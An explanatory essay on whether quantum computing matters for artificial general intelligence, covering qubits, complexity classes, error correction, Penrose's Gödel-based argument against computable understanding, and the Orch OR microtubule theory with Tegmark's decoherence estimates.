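# Does quantum computing matter for artificial general intelligence?

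## The question and the quantum computing behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states, such as the energy levels of single atoms. Physicists call all other computers classical, including the graphics chips that run today's AI. Since about 1990, some physicists, philosophers and companies have argued that general intelligence needs quantum physics or would at least benefit from quantum computers, but most AI researchers disregard the idea.

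### Three claims

People tend to conflate three claims about quantum computing and AGI. The necessity claim is that AGI is impossible without quantum effects, and it usually rests on the idea that the human brain depends on them. The advantage claim is that quantum computers would bring AGI sooner or make it stronger. The preparation claim is that people preparing for AGI, for instance by working on its safety, should study quantum computing now.

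Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose the brain exploits a quantum process that has nothing in common with how a quantum computer operates. Then AGI needs quantum effects, but quantum computers bring it no closer and a safety researcher learns nothing useful by studying them. Or suppose ordinary chips are enough for AGI, but a quantum computer would train it in a tenth of the time. Then only the advantage claim need hold, since researchers can allow for a faster machine without knowing how it works. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) similarly recommend treating quantum computing as a "black box accelerator".

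The preparation claim can also stand alone. AGI might run on ordinary chips and gain nothing from quantum ones, while quantum computers turn out to be handy for supervising it. Sevilla and Moreno themselves describe an overseer who owns a quantum computer and uses it to run checks that a purely classical AI system could not carry out in any reasonable time. (They don't expect this to matter much for now.)

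*Quantum AGI* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) adds a distinction between the program and the machine it runs on. Each can be classical or quantum, which makes four combinations. Perrier and Bennett focus mostly on the fully quantum one and argue that it would differ from ordinary AI in kind as well as in speed. For example, an AI system whose memory was an unknown quantum state could not copy itself, or read out and edit its own program, because quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown states. This restriction looks at least as much like a handicap as an advantage. The difference in kind also doesn't support the necessity claim, since one of the four combinations is a classical computer that simulates the quantum algorithm.

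In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) based his forecast on classical hardware and called quantum effects in human thought implausible. He mentioned quantum computing only as a "maybe" in a note about the longer term, though later writers sometimes cite him as an early proponent of the advantage claim. In 2013, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also qualified quantum computing with a "maybe" when he listed technologies that would transform the world alongside AGI.

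### Two qubits in numbers

A bit is either 0 or 1. Its quantum counterpart, the qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. A qubit with amplitude 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. A qubit is in a superposition when both amplitudes are nonzero. Unlike the probabilities of a biased coin, amplitudes can be negative, and in general they are complex numbers.

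*Quantum Computing*, a set of lecture notes by de Wolf (2019), shows the effect of the minus signs using an operation called the Hadamard gate. This gate turns a 0 into a qubit with amplitudes 0.707 and 0.707, and a 1 into a qubit with amplitudes 0.707 and −0.707. (The number is 1/√2, whose square is one half.) Applying the gate once to a 0 and then measuring gives a result as random as a coin toss. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time, whereas tossing a coin a second time just gives another random result. After the second gate, the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two contributions to the amplitude for 0 are both 0.5, which add up to 1. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference.

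Two qubits have four possible results, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with one amplitude for each. If both qubits start at 0, the amplitudes are 1, 0, 0, 0. A Hadamard gate on the first qubit changes them to 0.707, 0, 0.707, 0. A controlled-NOT gate then flips the second qubit wherever the first is 1, and the amplitudes become 0.707, 0, 0, 0.707. A measurement now gives 00 half the time and 11 the other half, so the two qubits always match.

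This pair is entangled, meaning that no separate descriptions of the two qubits combine to give those four amplitudes. If they did, the amplitude of 01 could be zero only if the first qubit had amplitude zero for 0 or the second had amplitude zero for 1. The first case would also make the amplitude of 00 zero, and the second would make the amplitude of 11 zero, but neither is zero for this pair.

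Agreement alone doesn't require entanglement, though. In *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, Watrous (2025) makes the same argument for two ordinary bits that are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Applying a Hadamard gate to each member of the pair distinguishes the two cases. If the pair was already either 00 or 11, all four results come up 25% of the time. In the entangled pair, the 00 part contributes 0.354 to the amplitude of every result. The 11 part contributes 0.354 to 00 and 11, but −0.354 to 01 and 10. The contributions to 01 and 10 therefore cancel, and the qubits still agree every time.

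If a stray photon or a vibrating atom interacts with the entangled pair before those last gates, its state can come to depend on whether the pair is 00 or 11. The two parts can then no longer cancel each other, even if nobody looks at the photon or atom, and all four results come up 25% of the time, just as for the ordinary bits. This loss of usable superposition through contact with the surroundings is called decoherence. It is the main obstacle to building quantum computers, and how fast it would happen in a neuron is central to the dispute over quantum theories of the brain.

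### What n qubits hold and what they give back

Each extra qubit doubles the number of possible results, since every string of bits can continue with a 0 or a 1. Describing n qubits therefore takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is 1,024 for ten qubits and about a million billion for fifty. Much of the excitement about quantum computing starts from this growth. Klusch, Lässig and colleagues (2024) write in *Quantum Artificial Intelligence* that n qubits can encode information that "scales as 2ⁿ", while n classical bits are limited to n.

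Describing the state of n qubits generally takes 2^n amplitudes, but measuring them returns only a single string of n bits. The measurement also leaves the qubits in the state that matches that string, so the old amplitudes are lost. A theorem of Alexander Holevo implies that a receiver can extract at most n bits of a sender's message from n qubits, whatever measurement they use. (If the two already share entangled pairs, one transmitted qubit can deliver two bits, but then the receiver is measuring two qubits.) Quantum mechanics also rules out getting around the limit by copying an unknown state and measuring the copies. The amplitudes can still be estimated by preparing the same state many times and collecting statistics from the measurements. Sevilla and Moreno note that the number of repetitions this takes grows at least in proportion to the number of amplitudes, and so exponentially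 with the number of qubits.

De Wolf makes the 2ⁿ less mysterious by comparing qubits to coins. Describing the probabilities for n coins, which may be correlated in any way, also takes 2ⁿ numbers, but that doesn't make fifty coins a giant memory. Quantum states are more powerful than such probabilities because amplitudes can interfere.

Measurement prevents a quantum computer from trying every answer at once and reading off the best one, which is how the most common account says it works. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects that account in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* Suppose the task is to find a 20-bit password. Hadamard gates on 20 qubits at 0 create an equal superposition of all 1,048,576 candidates, and a quantum computer can run a password checker on that superposition in one go. But measuring the result gives only one random candidate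 and whether it is correct. The chance that it is correct is about one in a million, the same as for a random guess typed in by hand.

To do better, an algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers grow, without knowing in advance which answers are right. Researchers have found ways to do this for some problems, but for most they haven't, or the gain is modest.

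### What quantum computers can solve efficiently

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer can solve efficiently using random bits, with a probability of at least 2/3 of being right on every input. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. The 2/3 is a convention. Any fixed number between one half and one would define the same classes, because repeating the run and taking a majority vote can make errors as rare as needed. EXP is the much larger class of problems that a classical computer can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may grow like 2ⁿ.

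The classes form a chain, BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ EXP, where "⊆" means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left. BPP lies inside BQP because quantum gates can imitate the logic gates of an ordinary chip, and measuring a qubit after a Hadamard gate supplies the random bits. BQP lies inside EXP because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one. As *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) explains, a gate acts on the qubits as a matrix acts on a list of numbers. The classical computer stores all 2ⁿ amplitudes, multiplies them by each gate's matrix in turn, and then picks a result with the right probabilities, though this is very slow for large n.

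A quantum computer can therefore compute nothing that a classical computer can't, given enough time and memory. This seriously constrains the necessity claim. If a quantum computer could reproduce the brain's supposed quantum effects, a classical computer could too, and "impossible without quantum effects" can only mean "impossibly slow without them". Anyone who wants the stronger meaning has to look for physics that no quantum computer could imitate, as the physicist Roger Penrose does.

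The claimed advantage is in speed, so the claim still stands, but it depends on how large the speedup is. Sevilla and Moreno write that quantum computing usually yields a quadratic speedup, meaning that the quantum method needs about the square root of the classical number of steps. Searching an unsorted list is the standard example. Exponential speedups, where a classical method needs exponentially many steps and the quantum one only polynomially many, are rarer. Known cases include factoring large numbers and simulating quantum systems such as molecules, where the comparison is with the best known classical methods. Wildon (2026) attempts a stricter comparison in *Quantum computation and quantum error correction*, setting out to prove that quantum computers are strictly more powerful than classical ones, but such proofs typically count only oracle queries (calls to a subroutine that returns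 an item of the input).

The table compares step counts for a problem whose classical solution takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential speedup is based on an assumed quantum method that takes n³ steps.

| Input length n | Classical: 2ⁿ | Quadratic speedup: 2ⁿᐟ² | Exponential speedup: n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 million | 64,000 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 billion | 216,000 |
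| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 million |

At a billion steps per second, the three entries in the bottom row take about 40 trillion years, 13 days and a thousandth of a second, respectively. A quadratic speedup would therefore save a great deal of time if quantum steps were as fast as classical ones, but they are slower, which is a large part of the trouble with quantum search. The quadratic column also still grows exponentially, so the speedup only lets the user handle inputs twice as long before the running time becomes impractical again.

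### Physical and logical qubits

Step counts like these assume error-free qubits. Real qubits pick up errors from decoherence and imperfect gates, and these errors accumulate over a long computation. Classical engineers can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This seems impossible for a qubit, because nobody can copy an unknown qubit and measuring it destroys the superposition.

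Physicists found a way around both obstacles. They can spread a qubit with amplitude a for 0 and b for 1 over three qubits, so that the group has amplitude a for 000 and b for 111. The three qubits are entangled and none has a state of its own, so this doesn't copy the original qubit. If noise flips the first qubit, the group has amplitude a for 100 and b for 011. Physicists can then measure only whether the first and second qubits agree (they don't) and whether the second and third agree (they do). Together, the two results show that the first qubit flipped, and flipping it again corrects the error. The measurements don't reveal whether the group stands for 0 or 1, so a and b survive.

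Three qubits protect only against flips, but noise can also change the sign of an amplitude, which would ruin any later interference. Wildon's main example, the Steane code, uses seven qubits to hold one and can repair either kind of error on any one of the seven. The imperfect devices in such a group are called physical qubits, and the protected qubit they jointly hold is called a logical qubit. A fault-tolerant quantum computer is one that makes these repairs fast enough, and with reliable enough gates, to keep its logical qubits intact through a long computation. It needs many physical qubits for each logical one and a great deal of extra work at every step.

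Wildon credits error correction with making quantum computation "a practical possibility". The claim of quantum advantage depends heavily on error correction because, as Klusch and colleagues point out, the theoretical results in which quantum algorithms beat classical ones on hard problems always assume very low logical error rates.

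## Penrose's argument that understanding cannot be computed

Since classical computers can simulate quantum ones, anyone who thinks AGI is strictly impossible on ordinary chips must identify a process that neither kind of computer could simulate. Roger Penrose believes that human understanding involves such a process. He argued for this from a theorem of mathematical logic in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The philosopher John Lucas had used the same theorem in a similar argument in 1961.

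### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so exactly that a computer could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem, which implies that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence about whole numbers, written G(F), that F cannot prove.

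Gödel constructed G(F) so that it is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. Suppose F contained a proof of G(F). Checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic, so F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G(F) is false. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

F can prove the result of this reasoning, namely "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". But F can't prove its own consistency, because then it could also prove G(F). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and much of the dispute with Penrose depends on it.

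Penrose prefers a version about computer programs, which Feferman compares with Gödel's own in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Some programs stop and others run forever. For example, a program that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Penrose considers a program A designed to detect endless runs. Given two numbers q and n, A should stop only if program number q, on some fixed list of all programs, would run forever on input n. If A can't settle a case, it keeps running. A is sound if it never stops wrongly.

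When A is given the same number n twice, its computation depends only on n, so it is one of the programs on the list, say program k. Running A on (k, k) is then the same computation as running program k on input k. If that computation stopped, A would have certified that it never stops, and A would be wrong. So if A is sound, the computation runs forever. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work this out, but A can never certify it.

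### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas and Penrose differ in the details, but the core of their argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a computer program could reproduce everything that mathematicians are able to prove. Its output would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. Mathematicians' methods are sound, meaning that they never prove anything false. So F is sound too, and therefore consistent.
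3. By Gödel's theorem, G(F) is true but F cannot prove it.
4. Mathematicians can see that F is sound, so they can see that G(F) is true.
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts the supposition. No such program exists.

Step 1 is less restrictive than it sounds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, points out that a machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so someone with enough paper could write out its workings as a formal proof. This still holds if the machine includes a random device, as long as the device only chooses between permitted steps.

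Adding G(F) to the machine as a new axiom does not answer the argument, because the improved machine corresponds to a different formal system with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas describes the dispute as a game in which the defender of machines must first name a particular machine, and the mind then finds a sentence that the machine cannot prove. Even a machine that automatically keeps adding Gödel sentences follows some finite rule, and a mind that knows the rule can find another Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove.

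It isn't clear that a mind can keep this up. As Feferman explains, Alan Turing showed in 1939 that extending arithmetic in this way through longer and longer infinite sequences makes it possible to prove every truth of the form "this program never stops". No program can specify in advance how to continue at every stage. Lucas assumes that people could always work out how to continue, but the sequences become increasingly hard to describe, and people may well get stuck too.

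### Mathematicians make mistakes

The oldest objection is to step 2. Lucas reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested people are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it. Lucas replied that people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs give up a belief, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He thought people are fallible, but that a machine that only made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to the theorem.

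In a reply to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) accepts that individual mathematicians often make mistakes. His argument concerns what they could establish in principle, and he says they can normally find their errors with enough time and effort. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all the science that relies on it would collapse.

But self-correction doesn't require anything beyond computation. A very simple program can assume that every program on the list runs forever, then withdraw that assumption for each one that stops. The claims it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and no sound formal system can prove all of them. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only systems that never withdraw an assertion. However, the program's output doesn't show which claims will last. Mathematicians who revise their beliefs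 might be in a similar position, which would explain how they could be computational and still approach a standard that no program can meet outright.

Penrose also argues that some program could filter out the errors, since only a finite number of assertions matter for his contradiction. A filter that removes only the false statements does exist for any finite list. However, his argument depends on someone knowing for certain that a given filter works, which is a much stronger requirement.

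### Could anyone see that F is sound?

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) grants that people are fundamentally sound but disputes step 4. If people reasoned like some sound formal system F, they could prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but they couldn't prove that F is consistent. Nothing about actual mathematicians conflicts with this, because F might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody has shown that people can judge the consistency of such a system.

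In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose argued that they could. F consists of axioms and rules, mathematicians would recognize the axioms as true, and they would hardly be relying on rules that they found dubious. Chalmers answers that a simulated brain wouldn't look like a logic textbook. It would take in a statement, churn away and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can turn any such program into axioms and rules, but a single rule may then be about as complicated as the whole program. He gives neural networks as an example of programs that don't break down into axioms and rules. (Today's AI models are neural networks, and even their developers can't inspect one and certify that it will never assert a falsehood.)

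Discovering F by scanning brains wouldn't help either. The mathematicians would be using information from outside F, and a computer with the same information could, without contradiction, also conclude that G(F) is true.

Penrose concedes that a sound algorithm that nobody could recognize as sound is logically possible, but he finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory. Such mathematics did nothing for our ancestors' survival, so he thinks natural selection must have favored a general, non-computable capacity to understand. But natural selection could equally have favored a general capacity that is computable. Either would have been useful for hunting and making tools, and either might also have turned out to work for set theory.

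### Penrose's second argument

Chalmers thinks Penrose has a better argument, which most reviewers overlooked. It doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician learns that F captures all her reasoning. She knows that she is sound, so F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which is sound too, so she knows that G(F′) is true. But F′ describes everything she can prove, since she is F plus the knowledge that she is F. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove G(F′). This is a contradiction, so she can't have learned that she is F. Penrose holds that the contradiction follows even if she only supposes that she is F, in which case no system that people could describe would capture their reasoning.

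Chalmers replies that the trouble comes from "she knows that she is sound", and would arise even if she weren't a computer. He adapts a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough. Take any reasoner that can do arithmetic, draws the obvious inferences, is aware of its own beliefs and is certain that they are consistent. Using Gödel's method, construct a sentence S that is true exactly if the reasoner doesn't believe S. The contradiction then takes four steps:

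- If the reasoner believed S, it would also believe that it believes S.
- But believing S commits it to "I don't believe S", so its beliefs would be inconsistent.
- The reasoner can work this out. Being certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe S.
- That makes S true, so the reasoner now believes S, and its beliefs are inconsistent after all.

Nothing here assumes that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

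Penrose responds by restricting what the reasoner may assert. He imagines a reasoner that asserts only truths of the form "this program never stops" and believes this about itself without asserting it. S has the permitted form only if the reasoner is a computer, so the contradiction remains only in that case, which is what Penrose wants.

This does meet Chalmers's objection as he stated it. But what is left of the argument is close to Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent program can't prove its own consistency. To show that people differ from programs, Penrose also needs people to be certain of their own consistency in a way no program could be. He says that mathematicians trust their methods of proof, and that this trust amounts to believing the methods are sound. They do trust them, but they also trusted naive set theory, which turned out to be inconsistent, and Lucas admits that nobody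 can strictly rule out that arithmetic is inconsistent too. A program could have the same sort of well-founded but unproven confidence in itself. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes McCullough's own conclusion that the limit applies to anyone reasoning about their own reasoning and doesn't put computers at a disadvantage to humans.

A weaker conclusion survives, which Penrose states as "Human mathematicians are not using a knowably sound algorithm". He notes that none of his nine critics disputed it. Gödel was similarly cautious in a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, concluding that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Penrose needs to rule out the second option, but he writes that, put in those terms, it doesn't seem out of the question. Feferman finds it extremely implausible that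 the mind is a computer, but says that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

### Why a quantum computer wouldn't help

If Penrose's argument were sound, it would apply to quantum computers as well. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one, though perhaps very slowly, and Gödel's theorem applies regardless of how long a computation takes. A quantum computer that reproduced all of human mathematics would therefore correspond to some formal system F, and the five steps would rule it out as they do a classical computer. People who cite Penrose in support of building AGI with quantum computers have misread him.

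Penrose's account requires a law of nature that no computer can simulate. He expects to find it in a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity, and suggests that the brain uses it in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. In 1996 he acknowledged that nobody had discovered this theory, and called his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "admittedly far from conclusive".

Non-computable physics may not be enough to explain understanding. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every ordinary program, whether it will stop. A hypothetical computer with a subroutine that could do this would still have a Gödel-style limitation of its own, so by Penrose's reasoning human understanding surpasses it too. The same applies to a machine that could determine whether that computer's programs stop, and so on up an endless hierarchy. Penrose accepts this and calls understanding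 "something very mysterious". It seems at least as reasonable to suspect a faulty premise, since the argument excludes almost any mechanism that anyone could describe precisely.

Philosophers and physicists have proposed other ways of computing what no ordinary computer could, which they call hypercomputation. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024, *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*) reviews these proposals. Some involve time travel, or fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Others use qubits, because an amplitude can take infinitely many values and a single qubit might therefore seem to store unlimited information. But a measurement extracts at most one bit from a qubit, and physics appears to limit how much information any finite region can hold. Grabowska and Gunia conclude that quantum computers can compute only what can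 be computed by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer with unlimited memory.

They are right about quantum computers, but this doesn't refute Penrose, who agrees that known physics is computable and bases his argument on physics that isn't known yet. Their further claim, that quantum computers offer no clear path to superintelligence, depends partly on the assumption that runaway growth in machine intelligence would require hypercomputation. There is little reason to think it would. An AI system could outperform people at every kind of work while computing only what a Turing machine can, and a faster computer could still help people build it.

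### The Riemann hypothesis and what it tests

Penrose also made practical predictions. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he imagined a robot mathematician in conversation with its designer, and he later wrote that he didn't believe a computer could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". He expected a computer without genuine understanding to be "found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning", at least in most cases. Chatbots on ordinary chips now hold such conversations every day, including about mathematics.

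AI systems have also started to prove major theorems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the correct statement and that several independently written checkers accept it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports another full check, which found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

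Penrose's argument is about statements like the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians can write a program that runs forever exactly if the hypothesis is true. Lean's axioms and rules make up a formal system, and the hypothesis is one of its theorems. A program that listed every possible Lean proof would eventually reach the proof, though not in any realistic time. Penrose's claim concerns truths that such a system can't prove, so neither this proof nor any other in Lean could refute it.

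The proof is better evidence about how much mathematics a computer can do in practice. Feferman pointed out in 1995 that mathematicians don't find proofs by listing them all. They use heuristics, insight and inspiration, and he thought that machines couldn't share the understanding this takes. Claude didn't find its proof by listing them all either, though much of the insight may have been Alpöge's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), contrasts these months of guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most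 of which came from a single prompt.

A correct proof is evidence only about Claude's behavior, so it doesn't settle whether Claude understood any of this. Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate a person's behavior from what it takes to produce conscious awareness, and Penrose ties understanding to awareness. People don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge published no paper because, as Torres reports, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians accepted the theorem because the formal checks succeeded, although Penrose had stressed that the ideas behind a proof matter far more than the symbols.

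AGI in the usual sense requires only intelligent behavior. Even if Penrose were right about understanding, computers might still do a mathematician's work without it. To show that they can't, he would need to identify some work that is beyond them. Gödel's theorem doesn't provide any, because for every particular truth, some program prints it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related objection that a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce all of it. Penrose replied that the program would need an absurdly large table of stored answers, and that whoever filled in the table would need to understand the questions. That is a fair reply to such a table, but today's AI models can answer questions that nobody has answered before.

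## Microtubules: the Penrose–Hameroff theory of consciousness

Penrose's undiscovered law of nature could affect human thought only if something in the brain used it. The anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who had argued since the 1980s that microtubules process information, suggested to Penrose that they might do so. In the mid-1990s the two published a joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR). It is mainly a theory of consciousness, but people who think that AGI requires quantum effects often rely on it.

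### From tubulin to a conscious moment

Microtubules are hollow tubes about 24 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) wide. They stiffen cells, serve as tracks for other proteins that carry cargo, and pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. The wall of a typical microtubule consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. Each tubulin unit is about 8 nanometers long, consists of two similar parts, and can switch between slightly different shapes. All animal cells have microtubules, but neurons have a great many.

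Hameroff's early models treated each tubulin as an ordinary bit, with one shape for 0 and another for 1. In Orch OR it is a qubit, because it can be in a superposition of both shapes. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, describe roughly the following sequence:

1. Tubulins enter superpositions and become entangled, within a microtubule and then across many neurons.
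2. Ordinary processes such as synaptic signals and flows of calcium influence how this joint state develops, without destroying it. This is the "orchestration".
3. When the superposition reaches a threshold that depends on gravity, it collapses by itself, with no need for a measurement. Penrose calls this objective reduction.
4. Each tubulin is left in one definite shape, which affects the neuron's activity. The collapse is also a moment of conscious experience.

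Penrose suspects that the outcome of a collapse is neither random nor computable, and this idea connects the theory to his argument from Gödel's theorem. Objective reduction would also happen outside brains. Supporters regard the collapses there as disconnected moments of "proto-conscious" noise, and compare them to musicians tuning their instruments before a concert.

The role of gravity comes from general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two positions would therefore put space-time into a superposition of two curvatures. Penrose argues that such a combination is unstable and lasts for a time of about

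τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an object in two places, it is roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity. More mass means a larger E_G and an earlier collapse. An electron would practically never collapse in this way, while a brick would do so almost at once.

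### How many tubulins it takes

Hameroff and Penrose first set τ at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves of about 40 cycles per second that many researchers associate with consciousness. The required energy is then

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J

which is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Hameroff and Penrose calculated that this takes 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, as many as a few thousand neurons contain. A defense of the theory by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, gives a matching figure of 10⁹ tubulins for a collapse after 500 milliseconds. A collapse 20 times as fast takes 20 times as many.

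By the same rule, a single tubulin in superposition would take about 16 years to collapse. The theory therefore requires enormous numbers of tubulins to share one superposition. Sergi and colleagues, who support Orch OR, acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that microtubules in different neurons are entangled.

In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose began to allow much faster collapses, after about 10⁻⁷ seconds. To collapse that quickly, a superposition must include more than 10¹⁵ tubulins, around a ten-thousandth of all those in the brain. Ten million collapses per second is far too fast to match perception or brain waves, so Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two slightly mistuned strings do. Allowing faster collapses makes the theory easier to reconcile with short-lived superpositions, but also harder to refute, since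 no particular coherence time would count against it.

### Tegmark's calculation

If decoherence ends a superposition before gravity does, no gravitational collapse takes place. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly decoherence occurs in the brain, first for whole neurons and then for microtubules. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane some 10 nanometers thick. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions both inside and outside the cell. A water molecule that hits one of these ions flies off differently depending on where the ion is, so a single collision is enough to destroy the superposition. By his estimate, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for one ion and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a million.

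For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a place where the electric polarization of the tube reverses. The kink carries about 1,000 elementary charges and can travel along the tube. If it were in two places at once, it would pull on a nearby ion in two different ways, and the ion's motion would come to depend on the kink's position. He estimated the decoherence time as

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

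where a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of charges in the kink, g the constant in Coulomb's law, q the elementary charge and s the distance between the two positions. With s about as large as the tube's 24-nanometer width, the formula gives 10⁻¹³ seconds.

A neuron takes about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds to fire, and thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second. A superposition that lasts 10⁻¹³ seconds is about 250 billion times too short-lived to undergo gravitational collapse after 25 milliseconds. Tegmark adds that an undiscovered quantum process with better protection wouldn't help much, because it would decohere along with the neurons as soon as it interacted with them.

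### The reply

Hagan and colleagues accept the result for neurons, since Orch OR doesn't involve neurons that both fire and don't fire. But they object that the kink in two places comes from a model nobody had proposed. They keep Tegmark's general approach and change the inputs to fit Orch OR:

- They replace the separation s of 24 nanometers with the width of an atomic nucleus, which is about ten million times smaller. Nuclei contain almost all of an atom's mass, so shifting each nucleus by its own width already provides most of the gravitational energy.
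- They replace the charge of the kink with the weaker field of tubulin's electric dipole (its separated positive and negative charges), because surrounding ions screen tubulin's net charge.
- They assume that the water around tubulin weakens electric forces by a factor of ten.

These changes lengthen the decoherence time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. Hagan and colleagues also suggest that a gel of the protein actin surrounds microtubules during the quantum phase and orders the nearby water. If the ordered water keeps disruptive ions ten times as far away, they estimate that the superposition would last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. The gel would then turn liquid, allowing the microtubules to communicate with the rest of the cell.

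| Event | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence of a firing and non-firing neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with actin gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Collapse in Orch OR, 2014 version | 10⁻⁷ |
| Collapse in Orch OR, 1996 version | 2.5 × 10⁻² |

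(Ma and Wang misreport this exchange. They give Tegmark's separation as 10⁻¹⁸ meters and the revised time as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which would make the reply worse for Orch OR than the original criticism.)

The reply is right that Tegmark didn't analyze the actual theory, but its numbers are doubtful. Its estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while a collapse after 25 milliseconds requires 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a joint superposition. The surroundings can destroy this superposition by disturbing any one tubulin. If the disturbances are independent and follow Tegmark's equations, the time is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins. The estimate of 10⁻⁴ seconds then becomes less than a billionth of a second, and even the most favorable estimate with gel, 10⁻¹ seconds, becomes less than a millionth.

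The tiny separation is questionable too. Hagan and colleagues assume that tubulin's change of shape moves its mass by about a tenth of the radius of one of its two parts, or roughly 0.2 nanometers. That distance is tens of thousands of times the width of an atomic nucleus, and the electric charges presumably move just as far as the mass.

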